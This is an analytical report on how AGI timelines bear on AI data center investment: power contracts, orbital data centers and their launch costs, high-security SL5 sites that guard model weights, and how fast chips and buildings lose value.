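A month's delay costs a company a full month's revenue only if it can't earn that revenue later. This is most likely when it has already bought the chips. The computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $28 billion per gigawatt. If newer chips make it obsolete after five years, whether or not it has been running, the owner loses about $470 million per gigawatt for each month it sits idle.

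A company that hasn't bought anything yet is in a different position. If the $41 billion campus earns $10 billion a year for five years and has no running costs, its net present value at a 3% discount rate is about $4.8 billion. If the company postpones the whole project by a year and the market hasn't changed, the same spending and revenue come a year later. That delay costs about $140 million, far less than the $1.75 billion premium for on-site power.

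A long, expected wait for power can therefore cost a company less than a short, unexpected delay. A company facing a five-year grid queue can put off ordering chips until the power is nearly ready. But if the chips have arrived and the power is six months late, the company has to pay for equipment it can't use. According to Holbrook and colleagues, one advantage of on-site power is that suppliers often accept larger penalties for late delivery than utilities do.

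Timeline beliefs matter because the market may change. Suppose on-site power would let the campus open six months sooner, and the company hasn't bought its chips. Waiting loses $5 billion of revenue if the best prices will be gone by the later date, but costs about $70 million if the market will be just as good. The $1.75 billion premium for on-site power is worth paying if the chance that the best prices will be gone is above about 34%.

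Someone who expects AGI within three years might put the chance much higher. If AGI brought only a year of very high prices, a campus that opened a year after AGI arrived would miss all of them. But the market could also close without AGI, because competitors opened enough data centers or signed up the customers first, so a builder who expects AGI in 2050 might pay the same premium for earlier electricity.

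### What a power contract shows about a timeline

The same companies rent turbines, which suit short AGI timelines, and order reactors, which suit long ones, so they don't seem to choose their power mainly by when they expect AGI. Microsoft signed up for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power in 2026 while waiting for Three Mile Island to restart. Meta is building gas plants in Ohio and has agreements for more than 6 gigawatts of nuclear power.

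A reactor due in 2035 would come too late to help anyone reach AGI in 2028, but it could still be a good investment if AGI arrives that year and greatly increases demand for computing, making power even scarcer. A company that expects AGI in 2045 might want the same reactor to serve ordinary cloud customers. A contract for the reactor would be hard to explain only if the company signing it expected demand for electricity to collapse soon after AGI.

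Many of these contracts also commit the buyer to very little. Agreements between data center operators and developers of small reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts about a year later, but IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes them as conditional. A technology company can sign one to keep nuclear power as an option, or to meet its climate goals, without a firm view about 2035. The amount it would lose by canceling would be better evidence of its beliefs than the number of gigawatts.

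Gas contracts are firmer but no easier to interpret. Because customers are already waiting for compute, two months of extra revenue can justify the premium in the example, even if the buyer doesn't believe in AGI. Some buyers have no site for their turbines and apparently hope to resell them at a profit. If a company paid a premium that it could recover only if AGI arrived by a particular date, that would be stronger evidence that it expects AGI soon.

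Turbine makers have a more direct stake in demand after 2030, because a new factory has to sell turbines for many years. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues found that few manufacturers seemed "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI was coming soon. GE Vernova was raising production to 24 gigawatts a year, which would only return it to its 2007–2016 level, and Siemens Energy was expanding without building new factories. Engine makers have been bolder. INNIO plans to roughly triple its output to about 10 gigawatts a year by 2030.

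The turbine makers' caution may reflect their past more than their view of AI. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2001, near the end of a boom driven partly by expectations about the internet. Its production later fell below 10 gigawatts a year. A manufacturer that has been through such a collapse might refuse to build a factory even if it thought AGI would probably arrive by 2030.

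## Data centers in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the wait for electricity by launching solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips and exchange data with customers on Earth. Very little of this capacity is likely to exist before 2030, so its value depends on whether AGI arrives before then and on how much compute people want afterward.

### Who plans to build them

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has the largest plan. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that licenses satellites, approved a network of up to one million computing satellites that SpaceX calls Starmind. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), the company must have one satellite in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040, or lose the license. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites,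 175 Gigawatts* (2026) puts each satellite's average computing load at 175 kilowatts, which would total 17.5 gigawatts for 100,000 satellites and 175 gigawatts for one million.

The license requires nothing for seven years, but Musk wants to move much faster. In August, he announced a first launch in the fourth quarter of 2027 and "significant scale in 2028", according to Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν* (2026). By November, the target had moved up to the third quarter of 2027, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). The satellites will carry Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, a half-tonne computer with 72 graphics chips, which was unveiled on December 1. One analyst forecasts that SpaceX could have 5 gigawatts in orbit by 2028, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital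 data centers* (2026).

Google is more cautious. In October 2026, it launched a prototype for Project Suncatcher with four AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar power, and it plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, Google describes the project as research and thinks orbital clusters could become feasible around 2035 if launch costs fall to about $200 per kilogram. Leicht (2026) reports that the startup Starcloud has run a single Nvidia chip in orbit and raised $250 million on plans for 88,000 satellites and 20 gigawatts. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied to launch 51,600 satellites.

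### What Starship has to do

SpaceX's plan depends on Starship, a two-stage rocket. A booster lifts the upper stage, called the Ship, which then carries the cargo to orbit. By early 2026, SpaceX had caught boosters with the arms of its launch tower and reused some of them, but it had never recovered a Ship.

The Ship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, 2026, and again on November 13, releasing 26 internet satellites each time, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. The next day, SpaceX caught a Ship for the first time. It lost the booster from the same flight after a low-fuel alarm, IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports. At that point, SpaceX had never caught both stages in one mission or flown a Ship twice.

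Forethought estimates what reuse would do to the cost of a launch. It assumes that a booster costs $60 million to build and a Ship $30 million:

cost per flight = $60 million/b + $30 million/s + operating costs

Here b and s are the number of flights each booster and each Ship makes. If both make ten flights and operating costs are $5 million, a flight costs $14 million. A reusable Starship carries 150 tonnes, so the payload costs $93 per kilogram to launch.

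| | Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 1 | 1 | $475 |
| Reuse of the booster only | 10 | 1 | $228 |
| Reuse of both stages | 10 | 10 | $93 |
| Reuse comparable to SpaceX's Falcon rocket | 25 | 25 | $51 |

The November catch matters because throwing away a Ship on every flight would keep the cost at about $194 per kilogram, even if boosters never wore out. But a single catch doesn't show that a Ship can fly ten times. Its heat shield has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C without expensive repairs, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield Starship's biggest remaining problem.

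### What a gigawatt costs on Earth and in orbit

Forethought compares its three kinds of site on Earth with three cases in orbit, again for one gigawatt over five years. Computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in all six, so the last column shows where the costs differ.

| Site | Total cost | Cost without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
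| Earth, grid connection | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Earth, solar with batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Launches cost roughly $1,500 per kilogram when Forethought published the model in May 2026. One of the model's scenarios implies launching about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, which would take about 274 Starship flights. At $1,500 per kilogram, that would cost about $60 billion, more than the entire site on Earth. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume hardware that is 17% and 54% lighter than its equivalent on Earth, so only part of their savings would come from cheaper launches.

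The main advantage of orbit is sunlight. A satellite can follow the line between day and night around the Earth and stay in the sun almost all the time, so a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. It also needs little battery storage and no gas backup. With panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, one kilowatt of continuous power costs

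$1,198 + 17.56 kilograms × launch cost per kilogram

At $250 per kilogram, this comes to about $5,590, which is also Forethought's estimate for a plant on Earth with solar panels, batteries and gas backup. At $100, it comes to about $2,950.

This comparison favors orbit because it charges the whole plant on Earth to the first five years, after which the satellites need replacing but the plant doesn't. The full model counts only a five-year share of the plant, which helps explain why launch costs have to fall to about $100 per kilogram, rather than $250, for orbit to match the total cost of a site on the ground. A builder who expects the site to be worthless after five years would count the whole plant, adding about $4 billion to the cost of the solar and gas site if the full model uses the same plant.

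Cooling is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Space has no air to carry heat away, so satellites have to radiate it. The heat a surface gives off is

P = εσT⁴

where P is power per square meter, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and T is absolute temperature. Because of the fourth power, a radiator at 40°C gives off about 3.3 times as much heat as one at −40°C, roughly the temperature the International Space Station's radiators run at. With warmer, lighter radiators, Forethought puts the cost of cooling at about 2% of the total in the $100 case. Nobody has flown such radiators at this scale. With the station's 1990s design, the $100 case would cost another $3.5 billion, making orbit slightly more expensive than the grid.

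Failed chips are a larger cost, because no technician can replace them. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, the rate in one of Meta's data centers, so 62% still work after five years. It therefore adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. This may be too much, since on average only about 20% of the chips would be out of service during the five years. But radiation could make chips fail faster in orbit than on Earth, and the model leaves that out.

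Slow links between satellites limit the work that orbital data centers can do. Training a leading AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, but today's laser links between satellites carry only 1–100 gigabits per second. Google hopes to reach one or two terabits per second by flying 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central point. Starcloud would avoid the problem by docking 40-megawatt modules to a single structure, though nobody has tried to assemble anything like it in space. Inference, or running a finished model for customers, is much easier because a single satellite can answer a request. Early orbital data centers would therefore probably do inference and leave training to sites on the ground.

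### How quickly orbit could grow

Forethought describes a slow scenario and a fast one. In the slow scenario, SpaceX can't reuse Starships rapidly until mid-2030. By 2031 it has 18 of them, each flying every six days, and their 1,095 flights that year put about 4 gigawatts of data centers into orbit. In the fast scenario, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse by 2027, has at least 48 Starships by early 2028 and makes more than 10,000 flights in a year. Up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. Forecasters expect companies to build about 100 gigawatts on the ground by then.

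Starship met one condition of the fast scenario by launching Starlink's new satellites in 2026. The next, rapid reuse, is much harder. At 274 flights per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would take about 27,000 flights, and the analyst's 5 gigawatts by 2028 would take nearly 1,400. SpaceX's one-year record is 165 orbital flights, all on the smaller Falcon 9, according to Wall (2026) in *The heart of Starmind*. Musk's target is 30 Starship flights a day by 2030. US regulators currently allow 145 a year from approved sites, enough for about half a gigawatt.

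After two orbital flights in 2026, something near the slow scenario looks more likely. Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of compute before 2030, but thinks it could hold much or even most of what companies build during the 2030s. Both scenarios describe how fast people could build if transformative AI doesn't arrive in the meantime, so they barely cover a world in which AI designs the satellites and runs the factories.

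### What the critics say

Varma, in *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow*, cites aerospace engineer Andrew McCalip's estimate that a gigawatt in orbit would cost over $50 billion for five years, compared with about $16 billion on the ground. The ground figure is lower than Forethought's estimate for computing hardware alone, so McCalip presumably leaves out most of the chips. If so, the two ground estimates, $16 billion and $12 billion, are fairly close, while the orbital ones are far apart. Most of the disagreement is therefore about launch and spacecraft prices that SpaceX hasn't yet achieved. Repeated flights of the same Ship would settle part of that disagreement.

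Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* mainly raises concerns about radiation and maintenance. Charged particles can corrupt calculations and slowly destroy chips. Operators could guard against this by running three copies of every system, but that would roughly triple the cost, and no launch price in Forethought's model would make up for it. Forethought replies that standard error correction handles nearly all such faults and that inference tolerates occasional errors. Google's chips also survived about 20 times the radiation dose they would receive in five years. But Breakthrough Journal notes that Google tested them with protons of a single energy, while satellites encounter many kinds of radiation.

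The objection is much stronger against training in orbit than against inference, because in training one fault can disrupt thousands of chips. Starcloud's first satellite carries one AI chip and Google's carries four. These satellites may reveal a serious design problem, but five chips are too few to distinguish a 9% annual failure rate from a 20% one.

Varma accepts that cooling is manageable and argues that building data centers in orbit is a bet that chips will improve slowly. A technician can put new chips into an old building on the ground, but new chips for orbit have to be launched, even if a robot could install them. An operator who replaces chips often pays for many launches, while one who replaces them rarely uses expensive solar panels to run outdated chips. Varma assumes that the work a chip does per watt doubles every three years, which makes it cheapest to replace chips about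 every nine or ten years. If performance per watt doubled every two years instead, Varma thinks data centers on the ground would be clearly better.

SpaceX would replace each of its planned satellites whole instead of sending a robot. Old chips wouldn't take power from newer ones, and sunlight is free, so the owner could keep running them as long as they earned more than the small cost of operating the satellite. But the owner would still have to recover the satellite's cost before the chips lost most of their value.

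Excluding computing hardware, Forethought estimates that a grid site on Earth costs $12.0 billion over five years, or $2.4 billion a year. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, the orbital equivalent costs $9.4 billion, all of which the owner loses when the satellites retire. If both owners buy new chips equally often, orbit is cheaper only if the satellites stay useful for at least 3.9 years (9.4/2.4). At $50 per kilogram, two years is enough, while at $250 it takes more than nine. Varma's objection is therefore serious at $100 but much weaker at $50. It would become stronger if AGI sped up chip design.

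Breakthrough Journal also argues that enthusiasm for orbit comes mostly from short-term shortages on the ground. This is a good objection to the timing, because a company that joins a grid queue or orders a turbine today may get its power in the early 2030s, just as orbit might become competitive. Leicht replies that suitable sites are running out, that local opposition is growing, and that factories could produce satellites on a more predictable schedule than builders can finish large projects. Which view is right depends largely on whether demand keeps growing faster than companies can find power, which depends partly on when AGI arrives.

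### How the date of AGI changes the case

If AGI arrives before 2030, orbital data centers will almost certainly come too late to help produce it. Even in the fast scenario, they operate at large scale only around the end of the decade, and they would be poorly suited to training. A developer trying to reach AGI in 2028 would do better to spend its money on turbines to power data centers on the ground.

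Orbital data centers could still be useful in the expansion after AGI, because running large numbers of AI workers is mostly inference, which orbit can do. But if AGI arrives in 2028 and the highest prices last only a year or two, prices would be back to normal by 2031, when the slow scenario's first 4 gigawatts reach orbit. Forethought also thinks chip production is more likely than launches to limit orbital computing. If every available chip already has a powered site on Earth, sending some to orbit adds no compute. Early AGI strengthens the case for orbit if electricity and permits remain scarce for years after chips become plentiful. AI might speed up the construction of rockets and satellites, but it could equally help companies build gas plants and solar farms.

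Orbital data centers would make more sense if AGI arrived in the 2030s. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and another 30% chance of arriving between then and 2038. SpaceX would have time to make Starship reliable while serving ordinary customers. When demand jumped, it would already have factories and launch sites, and it would need only more satellites and flights to add each gigawatt. A competitor on the ground might still have to wait years for a grid connection.

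If AGI comes much later and demand grows steadily, orbit has to compete on cost. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, its total cost is 7% lower than a grid site's, a small margin for a technology with so many untested parts. If demand stalls, that margin disappears, because queues for power would shorten and companies with empty sites on the ground could offer compute for little more than their running costs. Lenders would also be in a worse position, since they could hardly recover chips from orbit. Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* notes that SpaceX's recent $43 billion of loans uses Nvidia chips as collateral.

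Of these cases, a shortage caused by AGI matters most, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company spends $20 billion preparing to build satellites, and launches later cost $100 per kilogram. If demand stalls, it launches nothing and loses the $20 billion. If demand grows steadily, it launches 10 gigawatts, saves $2.6 billion per gigawatt compared with the grid (Forethought's figure), and ends up $6 billion ahead. If AGI creates a shortage so severe that those 10 gigawatts couldn't have opened on Earth, and each gigawatt earns a profit of $10 billion, the company ends up $80 billion ahead.

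Let p be the probability of the shortage, and suppose the other two cases are equally likely. Their average is a loss of $7 billion, so the company breaks even when

80p = 7(1 − p)

which gives a p of about 8%. Without a chance of a shortage, the preparation isn't worth its cost. But p is the probability of a long shortage of power at a time when satellites are ready to launch, and someone who is 90% sure of AGI by 2028 could still think that unlikely.

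### Why SpaceX might build anyway

SpaceX could launch its own data centers at cost, while Google would have to pay SpaceX's price. Launch prices in 2026 range from $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram. At 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, each additional $10 per kilogram adds about $0.4 billion per gigawatt, and orbit is cheaper than the grid only if launch costs less than roughly $160 per kilogram. If SpaceX's own cost fell to $100 per kilogram and it had no serious competitor, it could charge other companies close to $160 and keep most of the savings. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only cheap heavy-lift provider for several years, and suggests that SpaceX might build orbital data centers at a loss then to secure the market.

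SpaceX also needs cargo for Starship. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Blue Origin has the same motive, since its satellites would provide regular launches for its New Glenn rocket. If demand for AI stalled, SpaceX could still use Starship to launch Starlink satellites. Musk wants about 100,000 of the new ones, which would take roughly 1,700 flights, and each would need replacing after about five years. A company without rockets or an internet network would have much less to fall back on.

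These incentives make SpaceX's forecasts weak evidence about when orbit will be competitive. Shortly before SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months, "probably closer to 30", which would mean 2028 or 2029. Breakthrough Journal suspected that the prediction was publicity for the coming share sale, and Insider.gr reports that SpaceX based much of its pitch for the June sale on orbital data centers.

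SpaceX's spending is more cautious. In the third quarter of 2026, $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital spending went to AI, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Its computing capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. It also plans a data center and gas-fired power plant beside its Texas launch site, with about $24 billion for the initial phases. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX and NVIDI Unveil Kyber Galaxy* reports that the permit application lists about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells. That is slightly more power than Forethought's slow scenario puts into orbit in 2031.

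## High-security data centers that take years to build

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without paying for the training or keeping its safeguards. A model that could do most cognitive work would be a target for the intelligence services of powerful states. Keeping them out would take special buildings, chips and staff, and no data center has all three yet. Data centers on satellites might be harder to steal from but easier to destroy, according to Forethought, and few will be in orbit before 2030.

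If AGI is close, companies will probably need a high-security data center soon, but they are also less likely to finish one in time. A company can still sell compute from an ordinary data center that opens late, but a secure one that opens after a model has been stolen can protect only later models.

### RAND's five security levels

The research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the attackers a system at each level should be able to stop.

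| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups running standard operations, of which they can manage more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states running one of their few top-priority operations |

Even SL5 wouldn't guarantee safety. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and said in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Their views ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. An SL5 site would be a waste of money if either extreme were right.

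Thiergart (2025) informally estimated in *Security* that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and aims to enable AI companies to reach SL5.

### What SL5 requires

The Task Force published a first draft of its requirements in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

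The building has to be sealed, normally windowless, and shielded to stop radio signals from leaking out. People enter through two sets of interlocking doors. Only staff with the highest internal clearance may go in without an escort, and at least two of them have to be present at all times. Many of these rules come from the US government's standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

The internal network has no outside connection, and each protected store of weights stays within one facility. A developer might therefore be unable to train a model across several campuses and need a single SL5 site large enough for the whole training run. Serving customers would also be difficult. RAND wanted more research on how to do it at SL5, and Thiergart asked whether it could continue at all. An SL5 site might therefore lose much of the revenue that pays for an ordinary campus, although Thiergart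 and colleagues expect internal research to become more valuable than customer sales as AI takes over AI research.

Current AI chips are also not secure enough. Each chip should be able to protect its own memory even if an attacker controls the rest of the server, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection. Manufacturers take years to develop such features, so buyers have to ask for them early in a chip's design.

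Staffing may be even harder. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting and monitoring, but they aren't sure a private company can investigate its employees thoroughly enough without government help. Thiergart argued in her talk that ordinary US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that many of its technical staff aren't US citizens.

A secure building also can't protect everything worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that research methods also exist in documents and in people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away. A state with plenty of compute might use stolen methods to train a similar model.

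### How long SL5 would take and what it would cost

According to Forethought, the Task Force estimates that reaching SL5 would take at least five years and substantial government support. Counting from May 2026, when Forethought published this, that means 2031 at the earliest. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

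The Task Force's own target is earlier. It wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues say that meeting this target "requires starting now". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after AI has automated AI research.

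Even the target may be too late for the work the Task Force most wants to protect, a company's approach to fully automated AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect an automated researcher in 2027. But the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which would leave time for a project that started late and overran by several years.

Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a full-scale SL5 site would cost tens of billions of dollars. An ordinary one-gigawatt campus already costs about $41 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, so Nevo's estimate doesn't show how much of the money would go to security.

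*Securing Data Centers* (2025), a Security Industry Association report, says physical security traditionally made up 1–1.5% of the cost of building a data center, excluding chips. The $41 billion campus costs about $13 billion without its computing equipment, so security at that rate would cost $130–195 million. According to the report, many projects now need more than the traditional share, and SL5 would presumably cost far more.

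Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study and then building small pilot sites that run AI models but don't train them. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and operated with private companies.

Work seems to be at an early stage. The Task Force is building prototypes, and Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which identifies gaps in the security of AI sites.

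### How much to discount a project that may finish too late

*The Game Board has been Flipped*, a forum post from January 2025, advises people concerned about AI safety to heavily discount any plan that takes several years, such as security at about this level if it is five or more years away. The post recommends assuming that China will be able to steal American models, which it says probably makes an international agreement much more important.

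The opposing view is that a plan should lose value only in proportion to the chance that AGI arrives first, as in Ord's calculation for a book.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SL5 site costs $30 billion, takes five years to build, and provides $60 billion of benefit if it opens before AGI arrives. The post gives no figure for a heavy discount, so the table uses 80%. In the last row, a partly finished site still provides 30% of the benefit if AGI arrives first.

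| How the planner values the site | 25% chance of AGI within five years | 60% chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy discount of 80% | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Discount equal to the chance of AGI | $45 billion | $24 billion |
| Same, but a partly finished site helps | $49.5 billion | $34.8 billion |

With the heavy discount, the site isn't worth $30 billion under either forecast. With the proportional discount, it is worth building at a 25% chance of AGI but not at 60%. If a partly finished site helps, it is worth building in both cases. At 60%, the project breaks even if the partly finished site provides about 17% of the full benefit.

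The proportional discount accounts for timing better. A planner who thinks AGI has a 25% chance of arriving first needs some other reason to discount the project by 80%. With SL5, there are other reasons, since the design might not work and the government might not help. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving first and a partly finished site has no benefit, the project needs at least a two-in-three chance of succeeding. A planner could accept the smaller discount for timing and still reject the project because governments move slowly.

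The post's advice makes more sense as a claim about priorities. On that reading, even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could justify making preparation for it a top priority. A security engineer who spends five years on an SL5 site can't spend those years protecting the models companies have now. But this is a stronger objection to using scarce engineers on such a site than to spending money on its construction.

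How much a partly finished site would help depends on which parts are ready. Nevo thinks each of his proposed measures would be useful by itself. But RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so a shielded building with poorly vetted staff might help very little.

Neither way of discounting accounts for how long a secure site stays useful. The site is most useful if AGI arrives soon after it opens, and it may be obsolete if AGI takes another thirty years. Suppose the site stays useful for ten years, and the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. The next table shows the probability that AGI arrives during those ten years.

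| Time needed to build the site | 25% chance of AGI within five years | 60% chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 37% | 48% |
| 5 years | 33% | 34% |
| 8 years | 28% | 19% |

Expecting AGI sooner raises both the need for security and the risk of finishing late, and for a five-year project these effects almost cancel out. Two planners with very different timelines could therefore agree on how useful the site is likely to be. The planner who expects AGI sooner should favor a three-year project more than the other planner does, and an eight-year project less. The table understates the site's usefulness if the site would also protect valuable models before AGI, or later models after it.

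Sarma and colleagues say that if AGI is one to four years away, much of the preparation would have to happen far faster or it may come too late. They consider this a reason to hurry, not a reason to forgo preparing. Their argument is consistent with the table as long as hurrying shortens the project.

### Building sites that companies can upgrade later

A company could build an ordinary data center now, designed so that it can reach SL5 later. Nevo and the Task Force both recommend developing this kind of option before anyone decides to use it. The Task Force's first draft therefore focuses on the requirements with the longest lead times.

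The company would choose the land first, because the site needs several layers of protection around the building. SIA's *Data Center Security Principles* calls for involving security staff before a company buys land or signs a lease. Thiergart and colleagues want shielding built in from the start wherever possible. Current data center standards rarely call for enough shielding outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, so most campuses under construction probably don't have enough. Meanwhile, the company would ask chip makers for the missing security features and start building a system for vetting staff.

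A company could postpone the measures that slow down everyday work, such as disconnecting researchers from the internet or restricting the code they can run, until it decided to activate SL5. RAND's experts argued most about measures that would hurt productivity, so postponing them removes one of the main objections to starting.

There seems to be no public estimate of what upgrade-ready design would cost. If it added 5% to the $13 billion cost of the one-gigawatt campus, excluding computing equipment, the extra cost would be $650 million. That is about 24 days of revenue if the campus earns $10 billion a year, as in the earlier example. A two-month delay to install the shielding could cost up to $1.7 billion in revenue, so the effect on the schedule may matter more than the price of the materials.

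Suppose also that the preparation would save $4 billion if the company later upgraded to SL5. The preparation would then be worth its cost if the chance of an upgrade was above about 16%, even without counting the time saved. Both the 5% and the $4 billion are invented.

Companies may still not pay for the preparation. Nevo points out that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises its AI, and that heavy security spending puts it at a disadvantage against competitors that don't spend as much. Thiergart suggests rewarding secure sites with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. An exemption that let the campus open a month sooner could bring in about $830 million in extra revenue, more than the assumed cost of the preparation.

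A company that prepares now also risks preparing for the wrong requirements, because the Task Force expects to revise its draft significantly. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* says that NIST's analysis is meant to lead to more specific guidelines and that following the analysis is voluntary.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) raises a more basic objection, concluding that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". It describes a special-purpose site with fixed software, no networking and very few people inside, whose users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions. Such a site could run a finished model, but researchers who constantly change their code would find it hard to use.

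If Comer and Young are right, many upgrade-ready campuses would never reach SL5, and Nevo's small pilot sites would be a better first investment. Pilot sites could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous only after its developer had trained it elsewhere. They would probably open sooner than full-scale sites, which matters most to people who expect AGI within five years.

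## What the assets are worth if AGI comes late

If AGI arrives in 2045, a data center campus that opened in 2028 may still be using its original building and power connection, but its first chips will be long gone. The cost of being wrong about when AGI will arrive therefore depends on how long each part lasts.

The table divides the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion one-gigawatt campus among buildings, power equipment and computing equipment, and spreads each part evenly over its useful life. Data center buildings depreciate over about 20 years, according to Goldman Sachs research described in Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026). The table assumes 20 years for the power equipment too, and uses five years for the computing equipment.

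| Part of the campus | Cost | Assumed life | Loss of value each year | Value left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $28 billion | 5 years | $5.6 billion | None |
| Building | $11 billion | 20 years | $0.55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Power infrastructure | $2 billion | 20 years | $0.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

On paper, less than a quarter of the investment is left after five years. The true residual value, or what an asset is still worth when its original use ends or disappoints, could be higher or lower. A working grid connection is valuable while other companies wait years for one. But if demand for AI collapsed, few buyers would need a building that can use a gigawatt.

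### What 183 gigawatts would cost

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of the whole US buildout by pricing one typical campus and applying that price to the projects he expects companies to finish. A 200-megawatt campus has about 167 megawatts left for computers after cooling and other overheads, enough to run roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips. At about $4 million per rack, these account for most of the $5.6 billion he allows for computing equipment.

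CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* reports that the researcher expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, compared with the 57 gigawatts now installed. At $41 billion each, those gigawatts would cost about $7.5 trillion. His total for 2025–2032 is higher, at $10.3 trillion or 3.6% of GDP a year, because it includes early spending on another 118 gigawatts that he expects to open after 2032.

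The estimate assumes that the typical new site costs as much as an AI training campus and that companies build much of what they have planned. A separate forecast supports the amount of construction it assumes. Companies have announced 300 gigawatts for 2027–2030, but Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that only 121 gigawatts will open in those years. At that pace, the total would reach about 180 gigawatts by the end of 2032.

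The $10.3 trillion seems to count each campus's chips only once. If chips last five years, replacing them across 183 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion a year at today's prices. If AGI takes until 2045, ordinary customers would have to pay for several replacements before then. An owner who gives up can stop buying chips, which limits the loss to the current set and whatever part of the building's cost can't be recovered.

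### How long chips stay useful

Companies choose how many years to spread a server's cost over in their accounts, and a longer period makes each year's profit look higher. Microsoft moved from four years to six in 2022 and Alphabet did the same in 2023, according to figures from The Economist quoted by DSHR's Blog (2025). Amazon and Oracle moved from five years to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in January 2025. That same month, Amazon went back to five years for some of its servers. It attributed the change to faster technological development, particularly in AI, in a filing reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

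Critics think even five years is too long. Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). The investor Michael Burry believes companies replace their chips every two to three years. He estimates that using that period would lower the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over a few years, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia replied that its customers choose four to six years based on how long the chips have lasted and how heavily they use them.

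The one-gigawatt campus's chips cost $4.7 billion a year if they last six years and $9.3 billion a year if they last three. If the campus earns $10 billion a year, as in the earlier example, replacing the chips every three years would take nearly all of its revenue.

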